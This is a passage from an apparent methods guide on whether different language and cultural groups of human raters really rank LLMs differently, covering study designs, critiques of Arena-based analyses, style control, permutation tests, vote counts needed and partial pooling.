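| Nested, own prompts | Answers to their own prompts in their own language | Which model each group prefers in everyday use | Whether taste, prompts or the models' command of the language caused a difference |
| Nested, shared prompts | Answers in their own language to the same tasks | Which model does best in each language | Whether taste or command of the language caused a difference |
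| Crossed, bilingual raters | The same answers in the same language | Whether the groups' preferences differ | Whether bilingual people resemble their compatriots |
| Crossed, translated answers | The same answers, translated for each group | Whether the groups prefer different content | Whether the translators' wording affected the votes |

A nested design is good enough for some claims. A Polish company that wants the model its customers will like best can use the Polish votes directly, because its customers will also write in Polish and ask similar questions. The evaluator would be wrong only to attribute the result to Polish raters' preferences, since the prompts or the language could also explain it.

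### A nested study with five raters per language

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate five English marketing emails for readers in 15 places, including Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Taiwan. The emails were full of puns, idioms and references to holidays. One began with the Valentine's pun "Will you brie mine?", which models often turned into "be my cheese". Five native speakers in each place scored only the translations into their own language, from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (nearly perfect).

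Models can be soundly compared within a language because the same five people scored all seven. Averaged over languages, GPT-5 scored 2.10, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 1.84, and these differences were not statistically significant. Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.09. It scored far lower in Swahili (0.16), Urdu (0.15) and Afrikaans (0.32). Aya probably scored badly in Swahili and Urdu because it writes them poorly, though a reader who saw only the votes might conclude that Kenyans and Pakistanis dislike its style.

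Comparisons between languages are much weaker. Mandarin translations received significantly higher scores than Spanish, Swahili or Urdu ones for the puns, idioms and other phrases that raters judged separately. The models may write better Mandarin, or the five Taiwanese raters may have been generous. Van Doren and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for strict and lenient raters, but only by comparing each rater with others who scored the same language. If all five were lenient, the analysis would treat their leniency as an effect of the language. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to culture. For example, all five Hindi raters were men and all five Afrikaans raters were women.

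The study's figures also show that a low Krippendorff's alpha in one language is not by itself a sign of cultural disagreement. Alpha measures agreement between raters and is 0 at chance level and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was lowest for Hindi raters (0.27, level with Mandarin) and highest for Dutch raters (0.57). Van Doren and colleagues suggest that differences in cultural interpretation may explain the low values. But Hindi raters agreed more than Dutch raters on another measure, Gwet's AC2 (0.64 against 0.56), and also before any correction for chance (0.83 against 0.77). Alpha can be low simply because most answers get similar scores, which leaves little variation to agree about.

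Asking raters to judge language separately from content is an easy improvement. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a Basque voting site where visitors judged which answer had better content and which had better Basque. Visitors sometimes got a third question when the two verdicts conflicted. If a model wins on content but loses on Basque, its problem is probably the language. The separation is imperfect because a reader irritated by bad grammar may mark down the content too.

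### What Arena's language groups can show

Arena's public votes come from a nested design, in which voters choose their own prompts. Moondra and colleagues looked for opposed language groups in these votes and conclude that the votes come from "coherent but conflicting subpopulations", divided mainly by language.

Part of their evidence is that 72% of decisive votes cancel out. In rankings for single language families, the top five models also shift by an average of 5 to 14 places, and Grok-4 falls to last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family. A ranking fitted to a single language also predicts the votes in that language far more confidently than the global ranking does.

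The cancelled votes are weak evidence of disagreement between people. One person's votes can cancel out through ordinary indecision or because the prompts differ. Someone who prefers A's code and B's poems, for example, would cancel their own votes. The data don't identify voters, so in a language with 50 votes, one enthusiast might have cast most of them.

The movements in rank are harder to dismiss, but several things inflate them. The best models have little room to rise, so any noise in a family's ranking pushes them down. If the families' rankings were random, the top five would move by 22 to 26 places on average, so shifts of 5 to 14 places lie between perfect agreement and pure noise. The models' scores are also close. In the global ranking, third place is only 21 points ahead of tenth and 57 ahead of fifteenth. Even in large datasets, small changes to the data can reorder models with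 close scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two votes from an older set of Arena votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

Grok-4's fall to last place may also reflect a shortage of votes. The model came out on 9 July 2025, and the newest model in the dataset dates from 21 July, so Grok-4 probably had less time to collect votes than models released that spring. Its rank in a small language family may depend on a few dozen comparisons or fewer. Even if the result is real, poor Arabic in the model's answers would explain it as well as Arab raters' preferences would.

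**Groups too small to rank.** Moondra and colleagues ranked models for groups with as few as 50 votes, but linking all 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons. A few more votes would help only slightly, because 52 models make 1,326 possible pairs. Data on single pairs are thin even in English, the most common language. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same Arena release but kept only decisive first votes on single-turn chats of moderate length. Among the English votes that remained, only three pairs of models had 100 or more.

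Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which makes small groups look more united than they are. The global ranking looks weak by comparison because it gives the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes, but even an accurate ranking should rarely do so when models are close in strength. A 70% probability requires a lead of at least 147 points, while the top fifteen models span only 108, and Arena tends to pair models of similar strength.

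The same weakness affects their proposal to replace the global ranking with a handful of rankings. They found five rankings that together fit over 96% of the votes, meaning that at least one of the five scores the winner higher by a set margin. Five random rankings with extreme scores would fit about 97% by luck, since each has an even chance of putting any vote's winner ahead.

To show that language matters, Moondra and colleagues compared their language groups with random groups of votes, whose rankings had a much narrower spread of scores. This would rule out small samples as the cause of the language groups' wider spread only if the random groups were as small, and the paper does not give their sizes. A random group also mixes voters, topics and languages, while the votes in a Thai group share all three. So even if the sizes matched, the comparison would show only that something connected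 with language affects the votes, and that could be how well each model writes Thai.

Moondra and colleagues call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable because the first has at most a 0.53 chance of beating the fiftieth. They base this figure on a 50-point gap taken from Arena's website, where a 50-point lead implies a probability of 0.57. They got 0.53 by using e instead of 10 in the formula. The gap also comes from a different list of models than the one they analysed. Arena's website ranks hundreds of models, so its top 50 are all strong. The top 50 in their dataset include nearly every model in it and span 268 points. With that gap, the first model would have a 0.82 chance of beating the fiftieth on the usual scale, and a 0.66 chance even with e in the formula.

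One of their less prominent results, however, suggests that voters in large languages did not impose their tastes on the global ranking. For each language with at least 100 votes, they measured how often the global ranking gave the winner a probability of 55% or more. The share varied between languages but hardly depended on how many votes a language had. If voters in large languages had imposed their tastes, the ranking should fit those languages better than small ones. On average it does not, though the shares for small languages are noisy.

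Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give better evidence from the same votes. They kept 23 models and the four largest prompt languages, and set aside a fifth of the votes for testing. They then chose a mix of models, from which each user would get one at random, to maximize the win rate in the language group where the mix did worst. This raised the worst group's win rate on the held-out votes too, so some of the differences between languages probably recur. Part of the gain may come from averaging, because a mix depends less on any one model's chance losses in a small group. When they ignored language and chose the best mix for the pooled votes, its win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to choose it than on the held-out votes. If testing on the same votes inflates results that much with 23 models and four large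 groups, it must inflate them far more when 52 models are ranked from a few dozen votes.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for pairs of models whose order changes between languages. For the five most disputed pairs, two different language groups drawn at random disagree 42% to 47% of the time. Groups would disagree over two equally good models about half the time by chance, and these five pairs are the extremes of 253, so the rates are less striking than they seem. The clearest example is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking in other languages than in English, although Opus was the stronger model overall. Polish and Chinese speakers may like Gemini's manner, but Gemini may also write better Polish and Chinese or suit the questions they ask, and the votes are consistent with all three explanations.

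A comparison of two French rankings offers little support for a distinctive French taste. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that the ranking from compar:IA, the French government's site, has a rank correlation of 0.78 with LMArena's French ranking and 0.79 with its ranking for all languages. If French speakers shared strong preferences that others lacked, the first correlation should be higher than the second. But LMArena's French ranking is probably noisier than its ranking for all languages, which would lower the first correlation.

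Arena's rankings differ between prompt languages, and Khalaf and colleagues' test suggests that some of the differences are real. However, the votes do not show that speakers of those languages have different preferences.

### The same translations before Chinese and Japanese readers

Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, came closer to isolating raters' preferences. They had eight models translate 500 passages of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, into Japanese. Eight Chinese and eight Japanese raters scored the translations. Each group was half graduate students and half professors, all specialising in the other country's literature or culture. For each passage, a rater saw the eight machine translations and a published human one, shuffled and unlabelled.

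The four groups of raters ranked the models in largely the same order, although some groups were stricter than others. Students gave higher scores than professors, and Japanese raters scored accuracy and fluency slightly lower than Chinese raters did. The groups mostly differed by less than half a point on accuracy, fluency and cultural fit, which is still large compared with the 0.59 points between the best and worst models. But because every group scored every model, differences in strictness alone could not change the ranking.

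Some disagreements between the raters did depend on the model, and only these can change a ranking. When judging cultural fit, the Japanese raters were stricter than the Chinese raters on some models and more lenient on others. In interviews, the Chinese raters put more weight on faithfulness to the original culture, and the Japanese raters on what suits a Japanese reader. A model that adapts everything for Japanese readers will therefore score lower with the Chinese raters and higher with the Japanese raters. In this study, the effect was too small to change the ranking much.

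Students and professors differed most on readability, which only the Japanese raters scored, with gaps of almost a full point on some of the weaker models. Students gave the published human translation 3.70 for readability, lower than some machine translations, while professors gave it 4.52. The professors wanted a literary register that fits the period, and the students wanted prose they could read easily. An evaluator who had compared Chinese professors with Japanese students might have mistaken a difference in training for one in culture.

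This is evidence against the idea that raters from different cultures must rank models differently, but it covers a narrow case. Raters can judge a translation against its original, which leaves less room for taste than a request for advice about a family quarrel. Sixteen experts in each other's literature are also likely to agree more than random samples of Chinese and Japanese people would. The top three models were within 0.06 points of one another, so the stable order is mainly evidence about models whose scores were further apart.

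Bilingual raters are expensive as well as unusual. Scoring everything would have meant 4,500 translations per rater, so Wang and Di gave each rater a quarter of the passages, which still came to 1,125 translations with four or five scores for each. Only one person in each of the four groups saw any given passage. Wang and Di thought crowdsourcing wouldn't work for this task, and they could not afford to add more languages. Rating everyday chatbot answers takes less skill, since a rater need only read a second language comfortably. But people who do so are often younger and better educated than their neighbours, and they may not notice that an answer in their second language sounds stiff.

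### Translated answers, and models that resemble each other

Translating the answers removes the need for bilingual raters. The largest study to do this, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators put 60 everyday prompts and their answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked the best of four short answers to each. About half of the Indian participants chose to read in English.

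One of the four answers was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three to express different values, and the researchers selected them by hand. Most of these sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

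People varied widely within every country, and the distributions looked similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions, which separate countries well in answers about God or abortion, do not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts. A country's values survey may therefore be a poor predictor of its chatbot preferences.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The study does not rank the 21 models by human preference, because participants saw answers only from Llama.

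The contrast between varied people and uniform models is partly due to chance variation in people's scores. A participant saw about seven prompts on each dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common. Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on a dimension depends on about three choices. If people chose at random among the remaining answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they are much steadier.

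The uniformity of models' answers is better established, and it can hide differences between raters' preferences. When a model produced four answers to one prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, on average. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, some raters would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If both models give secular condolences, religious raters have to choose on some other ground, such as warmth or length. Religious and secular raters can then produce the same ranking despite wanting different replies, because neither model offered a religious one. Similar rankings are evidence that the groups agree about the available models, but only weak evidence that they would agree about others.

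To find hidden differences in what raters prefer, an evaluator can add deliberately varied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with an answer expressing traditional values to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values to 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Such answers help evaluators learn what groups want, but a ranking of models should use the answers the models normally give.

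The choices that Zhang and colleagues left out differ widely between countries. Participants picked the default Llama reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With four answers, chance would give 25%. Careless clicking cannot easily explain the whole gap. If Indians had the same preferences as Americans, about 70% of their choices would have to be random, compared with none in the United States. Translation may explain some of the gap, since most participants outside the United States read translated text. Comparing Americans with the Indians who read English would remove that cause. Until someone makes that comparison, the gap is a promising sign that preferences differ on the same content. It also concerns a model's ordinary answers, which are what leaderboards compare.

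Translation also has drawbacks. Four answers to each of 60 prompts in four languages make up to 960 translated answers, and ranking 21 models on those prompts would require 5,040. Good translators also fix awkward sentences, so the raters no longer judge how well the model writes their language. If a language model translates the answers, its style may affect all of them. Prompts that make no sense abroad must also be dropped, although local knowledge often matters most for these. Zhang and colleagues left some untranslated, including one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants also judged answers to questions they had not asked, and they might judge answers to their own questions by different standards.

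Letting each model answer directly in the rater's language avoids translation, but the content may change with the language. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. In a nested study, Hindi and English raters would have judged responses that differed in argument as well as language.

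### Whether to control for length and formatting

Raters often prefer longer answers with more headings and bold text. Many leaderboards therefore offer style control, which estimates how much these features help a model and removes that help from its score. The usual method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\Big)$$

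Here σ is the curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and each β is a model's score after the adjustment. For each feature f, such as the amount of bold text, Δ is the difference between the two answers in that feature, and γ is the weight voters appear to give the feature.

In compar:IA's ranking on 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved Mistral Medium from 2nd place to 28th and GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st. Mistral's models use a lot of formatting. Mistral is also a French company, so a reader of the raw ranking might have attributed Mistral Medium's high place to national taste, although voters did not know which answer was Mistral's. *What Wins a Vote?* estimates that one standard deviation more bold text goes with 11% higher odds of winning, after allowing for length, other formatting and wording. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places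 or more.

The adjusted ranking is not clearly better. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of models' capabilities, compared with 0.70 after control for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance. A well-organised answer may be easier to use, in which case style control removes some real quality as well as superficial appeal. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore recommends publishing both rankings.

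Adjusting for bold text with a single weight can distort comparisons between groups, because it assumes that every group likes bold text equally. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers contain one standard deviation more bold text. This raises A's odds of winning by 20%, or 32 Elo points, among French raters and makes no difference to German raters. In the raw votes, A leads by 32 points in France and ties in Germany. An evaluator who fits one weight to both groups, with equal numbers of votes, estimates the effect at about 16 points and subtracts that from A's lead in both countries. After the adjustment, A leads by 16 points in France but trails by 16 in Germany, a reversal that was not in the raw votes.

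When each group has its own formatting weight, the models tie in both countries, and the difference in taste appears in the weights. This analysis is the right one for testing whether the groups disagree about anything besides formatting. The raw ranking is better for predicting which model people in each country would choose, because users will see the formatting too. An evaluator should publish the raw ranking for each group, the ranking with group-specific weights, and the weights.

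Even a difference in the weights may not be cultural. On compar:IA, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3% after a longer conversation. If users in one country tend to have longer chats, they will seem to care less about bold. Length is also hard to compare across languages, because the same content can take up more text in one than in another. The published Japanese version of Wang and Di's passages was about twice as long as the Chinese when counted in tokens, the units in which models process text. Measuring length differences relative to what is typical in each language avoids mistaking a feature of the script for a preference.

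Vote data alone cannot show whether formatting sways a group or helps it, but an experiment can come closer. The evaluator makes a plain version of a few hundred answers, keeping the wording identical, and randomly assigns raters in every group to see one of the two versions. Suppose both groups judge the same answers, and removing the bold text and headings lowers a model's win rate by 5 percentage points in France but not at all in Germany. Then the two groups respond differently to formatting, and neither the prompts nor the models' command of the language can explain the difference.

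## Testing whether a rank shift is more than noise

Two groups drawn at random from the same city would also rank the models a little differently, because each group is only a sample. A crossed design rules out the prompts and the language as causes of a rank shift, but not chance. Before attributing a shift to taste, an evaluator needs to know how large a shift chance alone would produce.

### Why small groups reorder close models

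If a group supplies 400 comparisons for each model, mostly against rivals of similar strength, the gap between two models' fitted scores has a standard error of about 25 Elo points. On Arena's list of 22 November 2026, first and tenth place are 26 points apart. If the group's true preferences matched that list exactly and the ten models were evenly spaced, its fitted ranking would still reverse any given pair of neighbours about 45% of the time and put the tenth model above the first about 15% of the time. On average, the true leader would finish between third and fourth of the ten. Even this level of precision requires 10,000 votes from one group when the ranking covers fifty models.

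With the same number of votes, two models 100 points apart would almost never change places by chance. Moving one place across a 100-point gap is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference than moving five places among models with nearly equal scores. Evaluators should report each shift in Elo points as well as places, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

Reporting only the largest climb and the largest fall makes it easier to mistake noise for a real shift. With 20 models and ten groups, there are 200 rank shifts. If chance alone moves a model by about two places (one standard deviation), the largest climb among the 200 will average about 5.5 places, and so will the largest fall. Even when the groups really differ, chance has probably added to the largest measured shift, so the true shift is likely to be smaller.

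### Resampling raters and shuffling their labels

The following procedure compares the observed shifts with what chance would produce:

1. Fit a separate ranking for each group, with the same models, the same voting method and the same treatment of ties.
2. Use the bootstrap to get intervals, but resample raters instead of single votes. Each time a rater is drawn, include all of that rater's votes. After at least 1,000 resamples, the middle 95% of a model's scores is its interval.
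3. Shuffle the group labels. Put all the raters together, deal the labels out again at random so that each group keeps its size, and refit the rankings. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of shuffles that produce a shift at least as large as the real one is its p-value.
4. Correct for the number of models and groups tested.
5. Test the surviving shifts on fresh votes.

Raters in different countries must use the same voting method for their rankings to be comparable. If one country's raters score answers and another's pick winners, their rankings may differ for that reason alone. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) used data from six tasks in which crowdworkers either compared items directly or rated them one at a time. Comparisons derived from the ratings differed significantly from the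 direct ones (p = 0.003).

One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so twenty ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of twenty people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores this. They simulated two models from real human ratings, made one slightly worse, and checked whether a test could tell them apart. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters across conversations. It fell to 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. In a second dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches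 of 20. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, although the researchers tried only a few sizes.

The shuffle also has to move each rater's votes together. Suppose one Polish rater cast 300 votes, most of them for model A. Shuffling single votes would scatter these across all the groups, so the shuffled rankings would vary too little and the real shift would look more significant than it is. Because Arena's votes are anonymous, an evaluator can only shuffle single votes and treat the resulting p-values as too small.

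Shuffling group labels is a valid test only if the groups would be interchangeable if the difference being tested did not exist. In a nested design, the groups also differ in prompts or language, so a small p-value could reflect those differences as well as taste. If one country's raters are younger, the evaluator can control for age by shuffling labels only within age brackets.

The groups should also judge the same mix of model pairs. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each of 22 groups, and software chose the pairings whose outcome was most uncertain. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore have judged different pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, that difference alone can give the same language model different scores in the two groups.

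**Correcting for many tests.** With 20 models and five groups, there are 100 shifts to test, and about five will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. One remedy is to record the largest shift in each shuffle, across all models and groups, and treat an observed shift as significant only if it exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of shuffles. Small groups have the noisiest rankings, so the evaluator should first divide each shift by its typical size under shuffling. Otherwise, noise in the smallest group will determine the threshold for all the others.

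The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and suits a first search. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of 100 with k × 0.0005, finds the largest k that passes, and keeps the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the shifts kept are false alarms. With only 1,000 shuffles, no p-value can be much below 0.001, so a single real shift could never meet the 0.0005 threshold. Running 10,000 shuffles lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0001, which is small enough to pass.

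Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) initially found that raters' gender affected which texts they labelled sexist or misogynist, but the effect was no longer significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The last step is to test the shift on new votes, which removes the luck that helped it stand out. These votes should come from new raters and, if the claim is about everyday use, new prompts. An evaluator who cannot run a second round can split the raters in half at the start, search for shifts in one half, and test them in the other.

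A non-significant result does not show that the groups agree. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether teams in four European football leagues had changed in relative strength between two seasons, and found no significant difference (p = 0.971). But two teams met at most twice a season, so the test could have missed real changes. The same approach detected differences by age, gender and region of Japan in 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. An evaluator who claims that two groups agree should report an interval for the difference and show that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

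### How many votes a test needs

Take one pair of models and two groups, with win rates p₁ and p₂. The number of independent votes needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of the stated size. Near an even split, the square brackets come to about 0.5. For a difference of 5 percentage points, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 votes per group. Halving the difference quadruples the votes:

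| Difference between the groups' win rates | Difference in Elo points | Votes needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 14 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 21 | 4,400 |
| 5 | 35 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 70 | 390 |
| 15 | 105 | 170 |

These figures are for a single test chosen in advance. If the evaluator tests 100 pairs and each test has to reach p = 0.0005, detecting the 5-point difference takes about 3,740 votes per group.

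Showing that the groups prefer different models is harder still. Suppose model A wins 52.5% of comparisons in one group and 47.5% in the other. With 1,570 votes per group, an evaluator can probably show that the two rates differ, but not that the first is above 50% or that the second is below it. That takes about 3,140 votes per group, and even then the chance of showing it in both groups is only 64%.

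The Bradley–Terry model lowers the number of votes needed for each pair, because a vote on A against C also helps to place A relative to B. If every pair among M models of similar strength gets the same number of votes, the fitted gap between two models is as precise as one based on M/2 times as many direct votes. With 20 models, 157 votes per pair therefore give the same precision as 1,570 direct votes. Covering all 190 pairs takes about 29,800 votes per group instead of 298,000. An evaluator who cares about only one pair is still better off collecting 1,570 votes on that pair.

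The saving depends on each model having a single score that predicts all its results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes don't fit this assumption, most notably for similar models. Votes between near-copies are more decisive than their scores predict. A borrowed estimate could therefore understate how strongly a group prefers one version of a model to another, so direct votes are safer for such pairs.

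If the question is only whether two groups differ at all, a test can use fewer votes even without the Bradley–Terry model. Rastogi and colleagues propose a test that compares the groups' win rates pair by pair. They prove that the number of votes it needs per pair falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items (here, models). However, a significant result does not identify which models the groups disagree about.

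When each rater votes m times and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number of votes is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so detecting the 5-point difference takes about 2,980 votes from 298 people in each group. At that correlation, each group needs at least 157 raters, however often they vote.

### More prompts, or more raters per prompt

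An evaluator with money for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, or ten votes on each of 100. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They fitted probability distributions to five sets of human labels, such as judgments of whether a comment was toxic. They used these distributions to generate reference labels and the outputs of two models, one matching human opinion perfectly and the other slightly worse. They then varied the number of items and ratings per item to see which combination detected the difference with the fewest total ratings.

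Whether it was better to add items or ratings per item depended on the measure. For accuracy, meaning how often a model matches the most common human label, more items usually worked best. On the chatbot-safety data, the test needed 1,000 ratings, one per conversation. For total variation, which compares the whole spread of human answers with the model's, it needed only 500 ratings, but 80 per conversation. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty of Google Research conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten.

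That advice does not apply to an average win rate, which is more precise when the same number of votes is spread over more prompts. Suppose A's win rate varies between prompts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts gives the average a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Ten votes on each of 100 prompts give 4.8 points, because the result depends more on which prompts the evaluator picked. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real ratings, with rankings consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

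The simulation results are also less certain than a rule of thumb suggests. Pandita and colleagues did not collect new data to check their results, and they treated ratings of different items as independent. When the 2026 follow-up resampled real ratings instead, accurate results on the chatbot-safety data required at least 5,000 ratings, and accuracy was highest with 40 ratings per conversation, which contradicts the earlier result.

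A sensible design for a ranking has both groups judge the same large set of prompts, with one or two raters from each group on each prompt. Finding out which prompts divide the groups takes many more raters per prompt, and even ten per group are not enough. With ten raters, a group's win rate on a single prompt has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Detecting a 30-point disagreement on one prompt takes about 40 raters per group. A second stage could use that many raters on a few prompts that the first stage suggests are divisive.

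### When two votes decide the leader

Huang and colleagues tested whether a handful of votes decide the order of a leaderboard, which confidence intervals do not show. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change.

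Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the order of the leading GPT-4 versions and put GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. It had lost both votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a lot of influence in the Bradley–Terry model because it gives the stronger model a very high probability of winning. Removing three votes changed one of the models in the top five.

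The finding describes the worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. With ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow ties, changing first place took 29 removals. The two GPT-4 versions scored almost the same, so a very small change could reverse their order.

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions judged by experts, was much more robust. Changing which model ranked first took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between their scores would have the same effect, since Huang and colleagues found that pairs with close scores switch places most easily.

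The same check is useful for a claimed reversal between two groups, but the evaluator removes raters instead of votes. If leaving out two of 300 Brazilian raters restores the pooled order, Brazilian raters are close to indifferent between the models, and the evaluator should report this.

### Pulling small groups towards the overall score

Fitting each group separately makes small groups look more unusual than they are. Giving every group the pooled ranking hides all their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise:

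score in a group = overall score + group adjustment

The statistical model pulls each adjustment towards zero, and it pulls harder when a group has few votes or when the groups mostly agree. In the simplest version, with a measured deviation d from the overall score,

$$\text{adjustment} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\; d$$

Here s is the standard error of the deviation, and τ is the typical size of real differences between groups. The model estimates τ from all the groups together.

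HUMAINE uses a fuller version for its age, ethnicity and politics adjustments. Petrova and colleagues divide these adjustments by √3 so that the three traits together do not have a larger effect than one would. Within each trait, a language model's adjustments average zero, so they measure departures from the typical group. The statistical model estimates a separate τ for each trait. Before any votes are included, its settings imply a typical age adjustment of about 14 Elo points, or 2 percentage points of win rate. Strong evidence in the votes can increase this adjustment.

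Shrinkage can hide a real disagreement in a small country. Suppose A leads B by 20 points overall but trails by 40 in that country's votes. The deviation is −60 points, with a standard error of 30. The other countries are alike, so τ is only 15. The formula multiplies the deviation by 225/1,125, or 0.2, which leaves an adjustment of −12 and puts A ahead by 8 points in the country's partially pooled ranking. If its raters really prefer B by 40 points, this ranking is wrong for them, because the estimate was pulled toward countries that do not share their preference. With nine times as many votes from the small country, the standard error falls to 10, the adjustment grows to about −42, and A trails by about 22.

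HUMAINE's statistical model can miss minority preferences in two further ways. It uses one τ per trait for all the language models, so its estimate of a group's strong reaction to one language model shrinks along with the other estimates for that trait. It also adds the effects of the traits together, so it could not represent a preference specific to, say, older Black raters.

Some evidence suggests that combinations of demographic traits matter. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) shuffled demographic profiles among 104 US raters who had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Neither men nor women stood out as a group. But white men agreed with one another significantly more than with everyone else, even after a correction for multiple tests. Asian women agreed with one another less than with everyone else, but this result was not significant after the correction.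 Each of these two groups had only nine people.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by recruiting more raters from small groups and by publishing the separate and partially pooled scores side by side, with their intervals. If the two sets of scores put different models first in a country, evaluators need more votes from that country before making claims about it.

A group's ranking can differ from the rest because it puts the models in a different order or because its preferences between them are weaker. In HUMAINE, people aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those under 35. More ties bring models' scores closer together, which makes ranks noisier even if the groups agree on the order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Its statistical model gives each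 judge a multiplier for how strongly the judge follows the consensus, plus a term for disagreements that no multiplier can explain. An evaluator could apply it by treating each rater group as a judge.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the second term with one coding expert and two generalists. The expert prefers a correct but terse answer to a polished one with a fatal bug 62% of the time, while the generalists prefer it 15% of the time. The pooled rate is 31%, and more votes from the same three judges only make the buggy answer's lead more certain.

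### How much group membership explains

Groups can differ significantly even if their members have little in common. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and in six of them raters agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders. Three of these results survived correction for multiple tests. Yet agreement was low everywhere, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region's raters and everyone else. North Americans agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders.

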